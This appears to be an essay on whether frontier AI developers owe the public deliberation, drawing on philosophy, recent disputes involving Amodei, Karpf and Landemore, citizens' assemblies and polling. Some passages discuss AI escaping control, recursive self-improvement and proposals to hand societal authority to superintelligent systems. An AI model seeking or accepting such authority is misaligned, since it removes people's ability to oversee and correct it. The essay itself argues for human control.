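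The comparison is a good one, but consent is a difficult standard. Every driver puts pedestrians at some risk without asking them. If an activity needed the agreement of everyone it endangered, one objector could stop all traffic. To avoid this problem, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggested in "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003) that each of us has a right not to be put at risk by others, unless the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to our advantage. Driving roughly meets this condition because most people benefit from roads, everyone has to follow the same rules, and drivers carry insurance for the people they hurt.

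Frontier AI doesn't clearly qualify yet. The benefits may be enormous and reach nearly everyone, but no rule limits how much risk each developer can add, and no insurer could compensate people for a catastrophe. People can reasonably ask who agreed to a risk of extinction that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger puts above 10%.

Torres goes further, saying that companies that took democracy seriously would immediately stop trying to make AI more capable, because the public doesn't want it. Torres cites a 2026 Pew survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. This is weak evidence for Torres's conclusion, since people who are worried about AI may still want it with better rules. A majority vote also isn't the same as consent, because the people who lose the vote haven't agreed.

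Torres's complaint about broken promises is harder to dismiss. In 2016 Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI was planning a way to let people across the world elect representatives to a new governance board. No such board exists. Torres calls Altman's statement an outright lie, though OpenAI may simply have dropped the plan. Either way, Altman already saw the case for consulting the public in 2016.

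If rivals would impose most of the risk anyway, a developer can fairly claim to add only a little. But the leading developers can't all use this argument to excuse the total risk.

### Decisions that are hard to reverse

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that it can be better to postpone an irreversible step even when taking it now looks worthwhile on average. Suppose a system is equally likely to bring a gain of 100 or a loss of 80. Going ahead now has an expected value of 10. If waiting means losing 15 but reveals which outcome to expect, people can go ahead only in the good case, and the expected value rises to 50 − 15 = 35. Waiting is better here only because the step can't be undone. If people could undo a bad result and lose only 5, going ahead now would have an expected value of 50 − 2.5 = 47.5, and they shouldn't wait.

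Deliberation is one way to use the time, since people may discover objections the developer missed or realize they would accept a risk only on certain conditions. The philosopher Hans Jonas added a moral reason in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), arguing that modern technology lets the living gamble with the existence of people not yet born, who can't object.

A critic can answer that delay can also cause irreversible losses, because a patient who dies while others deliberate won't benefit from a later cure. This is true, so the size of each loss matters as well as whether people can undo it.

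Inevitability weakens the case for public deliberation most when that case rests on irreversibility. If another company will take the same irreversible step next month, a developer that holds back preserves everyone's options for only a month. But the form a system takes is often irreversible too, not just its existence. Even if superintelligence is certain to be built, people might still be able to choose whether anyone can shut it down.

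### Power that answers to nobody

In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argued that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could become cruel at any time without anyone's permission. In his view, freedom depends on whether people can check the power that others hold over them. Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a master who will almost certainly never interfere takes away very little of it.

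The same disagreement also appears in arguments about Anthropic. Its defenders say it is careful. Karpf grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but objects to a system that depends on it. He compares embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose severe fines. Karpf also argues that an evaluator who earns a fifth of what the staff at neighbouring desks earn will eventually apply for a job at the company. He quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who says METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

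Karpf is right about the source of the evaluators' authority, although evaluators can do useful work without that authority, as METR has. Amodei also wants a law requiring every frontier company to admit them. He and Karpf still disagree, mostly about penalties and who should write the law.

The race rationale shows at most that somebody will control superintelligence, which is no reason to leave that power unchecked. If a few people are certain to have that control, deciding who can overrule them becomes more urgent.

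### People who cannot get out of the way

Even if advanced AI is inevitable, then, that mainly leaves fewer choices to make. People still have a claim to a say in those choices, and arguably a stronger one.

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), described two ways people can respond when an organisation treats them badly. They can leave, or they can complain and try to change it. A shopper who dislikes one bakery can go to another and doesn't need a vote on the recipe. But customers of an electricity monopoly can't switch, so American states have commissions that hold hearings before the company can raise its rates, giving customers a say that partly makes up for being unable to leave.

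Applied to AI, the argument goes like this:

1. People who can avoid a risk at reasonable cost can protect themselves by avoiding it.
2. Nobody can avoid the risks of superintelligence by declining to use it.
3. Somebody still decides how large those risks are, which safeguards apply and who gets the benefits.
4. So the people deciding owe everyone else more say over those terms than they would owe customers who could walk away.

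If the argument works, an executive who tells people they can't escape advanced AI has given them a reason to demand more influence over how it arrives.

The conclusion depends on the third premise. Nobody can escape an earthquake either, but nobody can influence how it happens, so the people living nearby can only have a say over building codes and relief. An executive could therefore resist the conclusion by claiming that competition determines how AI arrives as well as whether it does, though Amodei, for one, denies this.

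The fourth step can also be challenged, because people can be protected without having a say. Airline passengers can't inspect the engines, and most would rather have a competent regulator than a vote on maintenance. This is a good reason to leave technical checks to specialists. But passengers chose to fly, and a regulator who answers to a legislature decides how safe an aircraft has to be, whereas AI developers still make most of the judgements about how safe their own systems have to be.

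### The case against more deliberation

Citizens can already influence these decisions by electing governments, which can regulate or ban AI. Voters chose President Trump, who opposes a slowdown, and Congress can pass or reject the bills before it. On this view, most people who demand another round of deliberation lost the first one. A company that followed a citizens' panel over an elected government's policy would be less accountable, because voters can't remove a panel.

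This is a strong objection to letting any assembly overrule a legislature that has properly considered a question and voted on it, but it is weaker where a legislature has not done so. Congress has never voted on how fast AI should improve, and Amodei worried in June that governments' early steps were at least a year behind the technology. One country's voters also can't speak for everyone else at risk. Legislators can't decide well about systems whose abilities only the developers know, so even on this view developers owe them a lot of information.

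Private companies don't normally need permission to innovate, and nobody held a referendum on the printing press or the web. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), Adam Thierer argued that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that society should deal with harms as they appear. Requiring permission would let established companies and the most fearful people block new technologies, and many good inventions would have failed a public vote when they were new.

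Thierer's default works because most mistakes are small enough to correct afterwards. Where they aren't, governments already require permission. A company needs approval before it sells a medicine or builds a nuclear power station. So the objection is a strong one against deliberating over every chatbot, but a weak one when a step can't be undone.

People outside the field may also lack the expertise to deliberate about AI. Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that citizens have a right to competent decisions when the stakes are high, and that most voters are too badly informed to make them. Voters have little reason to learn more, since one vote almost never changes the result. Very few people could say what would go wrong if a company monitored its AI agents badly.

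Deliberation can partly make up for the public's lack of expertise because it gives people time, evidence and a reason to pay attention, though whoever chooses the evidence gains a lot of influence. Expertise also doesn't settle every question. A machine-learning researcher may know better than a nurse how likely a model is to escape control, but not what chance of disaster is worth accepting for a cure for cancer. These questions aren't always separable, since someone who misunderstands how AI fails will weigh the danger badly.

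Finally, delay can lead to deaths or weaken security. Amodei feels this personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and that not building it might leave it to authoritarian powers.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each month of delay would mean 500,000 more deaths, a terrible toll for a public discussion. But about eight billion people are alive, so a month that cut the risk of extinction by one in 16,000 would save as many lives on average. Anyone who puts that risk at 10% should think such a reduction worth looking for. We can't tell from this rough arithmetic whether a month of deliberation would lower the risk. It might raise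 it, if a less careful rival used the month to take the lead.

### A rule for uncertain cases

Most people who make these decisions aren't certain whether a choice exists. Let c be their credence that no choice exists, in which case deliberation couldn't change the outcome. Let L be the expected gain from deliberating if a choice does exist, and D the downside of deliberating, including any delay. Deliberation is worthwhile when (1 − c)L is greater than D.

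Suppose an executive is 80% sure that nobody can change the outcome (c = 0.8). With invented values of L = 100 and D = 10, the expected gain from deliberating is 0.2 × 100 = 20, which is twice D. The executive should therefore still want to deliberate, unless c rises above 1 − D/L, which is 0.9 here.

| Hypothetical case | c | L | D | (1 − c)L | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.8 | 100 | 10 | 20 | Yes |
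| A choice is very unlikely | 0.95 | 100 | 10 | 5 | No |
| A close rival makes delay expensive | 0.8 | 100 | 25 | 20 | No |
| The developer will probably ignore the result | 0.8 | 20 | 10 | 4 | No |

L falls in the last case because it depends on how likely deliberation is to change the decision. If a good discussion would improve the outcome by 400 and has a 25% chance of influencing the developer, L is 100. If the chance is 5%, L is 20. Taken literally, the rule would let a developer avoid deliberation by promising to ignore it. We should therefore apply the rule as if the developer will listen, and treat a refusal to listen as a separate wrong.

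The value of c also has to match the decision being made. Someone might be 95% sure that superintelligence will exist eventually but only 10% sure that a company has no choice about a waiting period.

The rule leaves out a good deal:

- **Preparation.** People may gain from deliberating even if they can't change the outcome, because they can plan for it. If that is worth A, the test becomes (1 − c)L + cA > D. With c = 0.95 and A = 6, the left side is 5 + 5.7 = 10.7, and deliberation pays after all.
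- **Who gains and who pays.** Suppose the developer bears the whole cost of 10 but receives only 5 of the 100. Its own expected gain is 0.2 × 5 = 1, so it won't volunteer, even though deliberation is worthwhile for everyone together. This is a reason for a law that requires it.
- **Who picks the numbers.** Developers know most about c and D, and have the most to gain by exaggerating both.
- **Rights.** A court gives a defendant a trial even when the evidence looks overwhelming and the trial will probably cost more than it achieves. If people have a right to a say over risks they can't escape, a developer can't cancel it by showing that the sum comes out slightly negative.

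The rule is therefore more useful for deciding how much deliberation to hold, and about what, than for deciding whether developers owe any. It must also cover only deliberation that comes early enough to matter, which limits the forms that deliberation can take.

### Four decisions

| Decision | Can people avoid the risk? | Can the developer undo it? | Choice left to one developer |
|---|---|---|---|
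| Ordinary release | Mostly | Yes | Large, but a similar product is often available |
| Publishing weights | No | No | Large until others publish an equal model |
| Letting AI build its successors | No | Perhaps not | Large over its own systems, small over rivals' |
| Setting the overall pace | No | It can't recover lost time | Small if it acts alone |

**An ordinary release**, such as a slightly better version of a model already on sale, needs the least deliberation. Most of the people it affects are customers, who can stop using it, and the company can withdraw it. Torres would object, correctly, that nobody can opt out of an internet full of machine-written articles and faked voices. But many models together cause those harms, so it makes more sense to deliberate once about general rules than to hold a hearing on each product. The developer still owes people honest information about the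 model and a way to complain. A release stops being ordinary when the model can do something newly dangerous, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems.

**Publishing weights** is different because nobody can recall them. The risks also fall on people who never download the model. Accountability partly counts in favour of publication, though, since universities and small companies that run a model themselves don't depend on a giant developer's goodwill. The replaceability argument is often strong here too. If an equally capable model is already free to download, another one adds little danger. A developer about to publish a model well ahead of every open one can't make that argument. It owes the public agreed limits on how capable an open model may be, and tests by outsiders before it releases the weights. Someone else may publish an equal model within a few months, but that is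 long enough for somebody to misuse the first one.

All four grounds apply to **letting AI build its successors**. It affects everyone, nobody outside the companies has agreed to it, it might produce systems that people can't control, and outsiders have few ways to stop it. It is also well under way. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Claude had written more than 90% of Anthropic's codebase by September, and that Claude speeds up work on the next model.

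Anthropic chose its own 14-day wait, so a developer would struggle to claim that it has no choice about how long to wait. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Competition may explain why a company doesn't wait that long on its own, but it isn't a reason to exclude the public from setting the legal period.

The expertise objection is strongest here, but it applies mainly to the number of days. An assembly or legislature could set the conditions for letting AI work on its successor, such as requiring that outside evaluators have tested the model's honesty and that a named person can halt the work. Specialists could then work out how long it would take to meet those conditions. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, asks whether any public would permit recursive self-improvement if it had a citizens'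 assembly or referendum on the question, and clearly expects the answer to be no. We don't know, because people might accept it on strict conditions if they thought it would bring cures. But if developers avoid the question because they expect to lose, that is hardly evidence that they don't owe public deliberation on it.

**Setting the overall pace** affects the most people and is the decision over which a single developer has the least choice. An executive who says "we can't set the pace of the whole field" is probably right. Governments can, so the deliberation has to reach them. A company doesn't have to run a global assembly itself, but it does owe others the information they need to deliberate, and it should support rules that would bind it to the result.

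### Who should set the pace

The Statement on Superintelligence takes the most demanding position. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that people can do it safely and controllably. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, launched the statement in October 2025. Early signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and the former Irish president Mary Robinson (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

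The statement would bar developers from building superintelligence until the public agreed, whereas now they may build it unless someone stops them. Even proof that it was safe would not be enough without that agreement, which fits the idea that people are entitled to a say for reasons other than safety.

The buy-in condition is vague, however, because it doesn't specify which public has to agree or how to measure its agreement. Buy-in also differs from deliberation, since a company could win it through advertising, while careful discussion might leave people divided. The institute's own poll shows how loosely people can read public opinion. It found that 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation and 5% supported the present unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president,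 concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But someone who doesn't support unregulated development may be undecided, or may want a regulated race.

Amodei's September remark gives the public a smaller role. He treated time for deliberation as an added benefit of slowing down for safety, and he mentioned the public having a say in how people use the technology but not in whether to build it. If developers owe the public deliberation, making time for it is a reason to slow down even if the safety research finishes early.

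Lovely argues that governments could get a share of control only after the most important decisions have been made. In February Amodei said that representative governments might one day help to write the constitution that guides Claude's behaviour, but not yet, because legislatures are so slow. In September he told CBS that he would accept "some kind of joint governance" by a combination of elected governments, which would be "the work of years". Yet he thinks powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year. Anthropic once had about 1,000 Americans help revise Claude's constitution, but the company decided what to do with their answers and did not ask them whether it should build Claude.

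Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants governments to slow AI development, against the companies' wishes if necessary. If a developer had to pay whenever its products hacked a website, and officials enforced this strictly, it would slow down to avoid ruin. This would make developers more accountable without requiring anyone to agree on a speed. But liability works best for harms that a company survives to pay for. A fine can't deter a company from causing human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect it. Liability also doesn't settle how much risk the public is willing to accept.

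In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the Yale political scientist Landemore (2026) trusts governments less than Karpf does. Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity and is independent of both companies and states. Washington and Beijing are racing too, they argue, and each has an incentive not to slow down first. Evaluators who are invited by a company and judge it against its own thresholds can't reassure a rival government, so someone all sides trust has to watch as well. An assembly might earn that trust, but it couldn't punish a government that ignored it, whereas Karpf's regulators could impose penalties, but only in their own country.

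### Whether people should stay in charge

In late November the argument moved from how fast to build superintelligence to who should rule once it exists. In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many people inside Anthropic think humanity will hand some authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. They reason that if AI could prevent disasters better than any person, refusing would be irrational or even unethical. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should be okay with a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine it.

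Amodei rejected the report the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will, and wrote that AI must be subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He also accused rival executives of "vibes-based" positioning (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, doubts the denial, arguing that readers can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit.

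Part of the disagreement comes from confusing delegation that can be reversed with transfers of authority that may be permanent. Amodei has said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people will want to turn decisions over to AI, but also that there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. A city that lets software drive its buses can take the task back, but a society that gives an AI final authority over its laws may not be able to. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that freedom doesn't include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery, because the sale ends the freedom that was supposed to justify it. A public vote to hand over control permanently would have a similar problem, and would also bind later generations who had no part in it.

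Believing that superintelligence is inevitable can also lead people to accept handing control to AI. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who didn't want people to lose control permanently but saw no other option after superintelligence, "which we cannot stop at this point". According to Williams, Teslo estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, but Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks, so the figure is best treated as an impression.

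Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, calls this outlook a "silent consensus" and detests it. In a Harvard lecture he said that people share it because they think it inevitable, not because they think it good, as The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports. His evidence is that people who held this view five or ten years ago would have expected today's AI to cause far more unemployment than it has. That shows that they misjudged the speed, but not necessarily the direction. Ball concedes that he could be wrong, and that much of liberal thought might have to go if companies run entirely by AI began to beat those run by people. (Ball (2026), in *The Silent Consensus*, a written version of the lecture, carries a note that the views are his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.)

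Ball's concession shows how people could lose control without anyone choosing it. One company lets AI make its decisions because a competitor has, and a ministry does the same to keep up. No single step looks like a handover, so nobody asks the public. A duty to deliberate only about a grand transfer of power would never apply, so the duty would have to cover smaller delegations that are hard to take back, such as letting AI approve its own successor.

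Amodei also wrote in his reply that neither efficiency nor security is worth the sacrifice of "legitimacy or self-determination". If he means it, the need to stay ahead of China can't by itself excuse a developer from involving the public. He could answer that an authoritarian victory would end self-determination altogether, so hurrying now protects more of it later. That may be right, but hurrying would still trade some self-determination today for more in the future, and by his own principle a chief executive has no authority to make that trade for everyone else.

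## Holding deliberation while it can still change the outcome

People can only have a say in a decision before it is made, and with a new technology, that is when they know least about it. David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a society could change its course cheaply, but nobody can foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, firms have built factories and customers have arranged their lives around the product, so change is slow and expensive.

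Frontier AI fits the description well. In 2019 a government could have capped the computing used in a training run at a level almost no company wanted to exceed, but few people outside the field saw any reason to. A cap today would hurt companies such as Anthropic, which went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It would also hurt anyone whose pension fund bought the shares.

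Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He recommended choosing technologies and policies that people can easily correct if they turn out badly, and watching for signs that they need correcting. The dilemma is less severe for some questions than for others. In 2019, nobody could have said how good a 2026 model would be at breaking into computer systems, but people could already have discussed who should be able to halt a training run, because the answer depends much less on what the run will produce.

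### Whether AI moves too fast for politics

Even people who want public deliberation may think AI is advancing too fast for it. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree while an army cuts down his forest. He noted that in four years models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. In the several years Congress can take to act, he wrote, AI could go from "an amusing toy" to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

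Amodei discusses the Collingridge dilemma in the essay and describes how Anthropic tried to get around it. In 2023 and 2024 the company thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but it couldn't tell what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. It worried that a law written then would impose pointless duties and miss the main risks. Amodei says Anthropic has had this problem with its own voluntary rules, where requirements that matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance effort. So the company supported laws that only required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Lawmakers could use that evidence to write better rules later.

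By June, Amodei thought it was time for binding rules. He proposed a system modelled on aviation, in which outside testers would examine the most powerful models and the government could block a release.

Waiting for evidence works only if lawmakers can act on it before the technology changes again. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that policymakers shouldn't get ahead of themselves and should design policies for the dangers emerging today, while preparing to respond faster to new ones. Three months later he asked the whole industry to slow down, which his June proposal had not required. A legislature that began drafting from that proposal in the summer would, by autumn, have been working from a text that no longer covered everything he was asking for.

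But the years of delay come mostly from lawmaking, and deliberation itself can be quick. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) tested an online process in which AI helps gather a large group's views, identify points that people on different sides support, and draft policy clauses for experts and the public to revise. They ran it three times with Americans, on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information and wars. It took about two weeks and $10,000, and at least three quarters of the public supported the resulting guidelines.

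Officials cause much of the delay before and after the discussion. SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* lists a citizens' assembly on AI among the Irish parliamentary committee's 85 recommendations. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows the committee's vice chair still calling for one in June, when the second interim report came out. Ireland could have held several two-week exercises in that time.

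The speed objection has become more urgent since June. Hashim and colleagues write that some people in AI safety have given up on policy because, as early as next summer, AI might be able to train a better successor by itself. Hashim and colleagues respond that American states can move faster than Congress. On November 18, California published a report, commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, whose proposals would let the state cap this kind of self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work on it with the legislature starting in January.

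Even alarming forecasts leave some time for deliberation. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimates about a one-third chance that superintelligence will arrive within a year on the current path, which leaves about a two-thirds chance that people have longer. Speed is therefore a good reason to start deliberating now about rules that will be needed later, and not to begin from nothing each time a new model appears.

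### Who asks, how long it takes and who has to answer

| Form | Who sets the question | Usual length | Who must act on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative hearing | The committee's chair | Hours | Nobody |
| Notice and comment | The agency, within its legal powers | One or two months for comments, often a year or more for the whole rule | The agency must answer significant comments |
| Citizens' assembly | Whoever convenes it, though members may choose the issues | Four to twelve days of meetings, spread over months | Nobody, unless a law or promise requires a reply |
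| Deliberative poll | The sponsor and the researchers | A day or a weekend, after months of preparation | Nobody, unless the sponsor commits itself |
| Developer's exercise | The developer | A week to several months | The developer decides for itself |

Hearings are the easiest form of public deliberation to arrange, but the chair chooses most of the witnesses, as the Senate's hearings on AI showed. American agencies make most regulations through notice and comment, which requires them to answer significant public comments when they issue the final rule. If an agency ignores those comments, a court can strike the rule down, so the duty to answer is stronger than in other forms of deliberation, which normally carry no such penalty. But officials have already settled most of the rule when the public first sees it, and no agency can start until the legislature has given it the power to regulate.

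In a citizens' assembly, organisers draw people by lot, balance the group by traits such as age and education, and give members time to question experts before they write recommendations. The Belgian Federal Government held a panel of this kind on AI over three weekends in 2024. Such assemblies vary a lot in how much they affect decisions. In April 2017, Ireland's assembly recommended legalising abortion, and the government held a referendum in May 2018 that changed the constitution. In France, President Macron promised the 150 members of a climate convention that he would pass on their proposals "without filter", but he immediately rejected three of the 149, and parliament weakened many others. Since 2019, the parliament of German-speaking Belgium has been required to respond in public to the citizens' assemblies it hosts and to give reasons when it rejects a recommendation.

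James Fishkin, who now directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, devised the deliberative poll to find out what people would think if they knew more. Researchers survey a random sample, brief its members on the arguments for and against each proposal, let them discuss it in small groups, and survey them again. A control group that doesn't deliberate shows whether opinions would have shifted anyway. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) described an online forum for Meta that used this method, with software that managed the speaking queue, prompted people who had stayed silent, and intervened if anyone was uncivil. Each group also agreed on questions for a panel of competing experts. Participants in a deliberative poll don't have to reach agreement or write anything, so the result shows which options informed people prefer but not what they might have proposed instead.

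### What recent AI exercises asked and what came of them

*Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), by the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, describes one of the best-documented recent assemblies on AI. The assembly met in French-speaking Switzerland over two weekends in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses, and 734 people answered a survey. Of these, 177 were willing to give up four days, and the organisers chose 40 of them by weighted draw. The 177 volunteers were somewhat better educated than the other respondents, but the draw corrected for this.

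The members chose their own issues and wrote 20 proposals. They wanted a federal office for AI, a tax or levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and an independent body to audit ethical practice. They also warned that AI is developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics". None of the proposals would limit how capable AI becomes, although 63% of the survey's respondents were very concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The members may have thought Switzerland could do little about training runs in California.

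The Swiss assembly may not have been fully independent. The university's AI centre organised it and helped pay for it, and one of the centre's professors gave the introductory lecture. The members then recommended lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example of a recipient. In an exit survey they rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, so they apparently didn't feel pushed. But people who have just learned about a subject can't easily tell what their teachers left out. The organisers present the proposals as a "working basis" for debate, and no authority had promised to respond.

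The government of Snohomish County, Washington, asked how it should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes an assembly of 40 randomly selected residents who met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. The question suited the county because it can decide which software its own staff use. New America lists two county representatives among the speakers at a November event about the assembly, but doesn't mention any decision that the recommendations changed.

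Companies have also sponsored deliberative polls. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in a forum organised by Stanford with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Academics and civil society groups checked the briefing for balance. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them in medicine or finance. They became more open to such uses if there were safeguards, such as agents asking for a person's approval before completing an action. Executives at Meta and Cohere praised the forum but did not commit their companies to any particular change. Participants were asked how agents should behave, not whether or how fast to develop them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the companies involved.

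A month earlier, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado had deliberated about Colorado's AI law, with control groups of 273 and 67. The law covers algorithms that help decide matters such as who gets a job or a home, and Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* notes that the discussion didn't cover generative AI. Colorado had passed the law in 2024, but it hadn't yet taken effect. Legislators had already decided to have such a law, but they could still have amended it.

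Deliberation doesn't reliably turn people against AI. The Swiss members reported a more favourable view of AI at the end. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* summarises a controlled experiment in which people who learned more about concrete uses of AI in decision-making became more supportive of it. Both results are about using AI, so they may not carry over to building superintelligence. Still, they should make both developers and critics less sure that an informed public would oppose the developers' plans.

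### When the developer runs the exercise

In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project consulted about 1,000 Americans through Polis, an online tool. According to Anthropic, participants could submit principles for a chatbot and vote on other people's. The company combined the results into a constitution and trained a model on it. Polis doesn't let people reply to one another, so few participants had to defend a view against somebody who disagreed.

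Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the model trained with the public's input was less biased in some areas than the one trained on Anthropic's own principles. So the public's input seems to have improved the product. But the experiment didn't give the public a lasting role. When Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026, a small internal team had again written it, with advice from some outside experts and from the model.

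OpenAI's project of the same year, Democratic Inputs to AI, funded ten teams out of nearly 1,000 applicants, including Konya and colleagues, to test ways of consulting the public. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, argues that this sort of outcome occurs because voluntary principles "persist until they become inconvenient". Its example is OpenAI, which announced personalised advertising in January 2026 after two years of calling advertising incompatible with trustworthy AI.

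Landemore nevertheless wants the companies to run a much bigger exercise, because each can reach about a billion people and no government can. Within months, AI models would first interview people around the world and draft a statement of what those people want from AI. Online discussions between people would then test and correct the draft. If time allowed, citizens' assemblies and referendums in many countries would follow, and their results could replace the earlier ones. The first step is technically possible, since Anthropic has used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week.

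People who avoid AI would be missing from such an exercise, and the developers would control the software that summarised everyone's views. Landemore acknowledges the problem of bias, citing an investigation by The Economist which found that leading models' answers often reflect more extreme values than those of the average person surveyed, and in some cases are more secular or individualist than those of any society on Earth. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, adds that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern this kind of deliberation. A quick AI-run consultation might be a good way to find out which questions people care about, but it would be a poor basis for a decision that the developers themselves want to make.

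### A debate that came too late and too early

The clearest warning about timing is "GM Nation?", a national debate about genetically modified crops that the British government sponsored in the summer of 2003. An independent board ran it for about six weeks, with more than 600 meetings around the country. About 37,000 people returned questionnaires, and more than half said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain. But these people had chosen to take part, and researchers who surveyed a representative sample that summer found far more people who were undecided.

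The debate came too early to use the results of the government's main field trials, which tested how the crops and their weedkillers affected wildlife. Those results were published in October, three months after the meetings ended. The debate also came too late to decide what many participants most wanted to discuss, because European law already controlled which crops farmers could grow, and a government couldn't refuse one merely because the public disliked it.

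In March 2004 ministers used the field trial results to reject GM beet and oilseed rape and approve one type of GM maize, subject to conditions. Bayer, which owned the maize, withdrew it within weeks and blamed the conditions. Public hostility may have made both the government and the company more cautious, but it's hard to tell how much the debate contributed.

Participants in the public debate on GM crops had talked about company profits, poor countries and whether they could trust the government. None of this helped ministers decide whether a particular variety of maize harmed wildlife. In effect, the public discussed whether anyone should grow them at all, while officials could choose only which crops to allow. An AI exercise would fail in the same way if people spent months discussing whether to build superintelligence and then sent their answer to an agency that could only adjust the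 testing rules.

Experts who meet early can also set too narrow an agenda. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, writing in The Conversation in 2023, suggested that if the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA had sought wider public input, it would probably have discussed cost and access as well as safety. They think this might have kept gene therapies for sickle cell disease from becoming so expensive. That is only a guess, since many later decisions affected those prices. But the scientists at Asilomar were unlikely to raise a question that didn't affect their own work.

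### What opinion polls can and cannot settle

Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collected the wording of five national polls from 2026.

| Pollster and dates | Sample | View | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist/YouGov, October 2–5 | 1,381 registered voters | AI is "advancing" too quickly | 71% |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | AI in the US is "developing" too fast | 64% |
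| Quinnipiac, September 24–27 | 1,202 adults | Companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated" | 77% |
| CBS News/YouGov, September 16–18 | 2,051 adults | US companies should stop or slow development | 55% |
| Fox News, January 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters | The "use" of AI is moving too quickly | 59% |

Most Americans also want more regulation of AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. In October, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more, up six points since December 2025, while only 12% wanted less.

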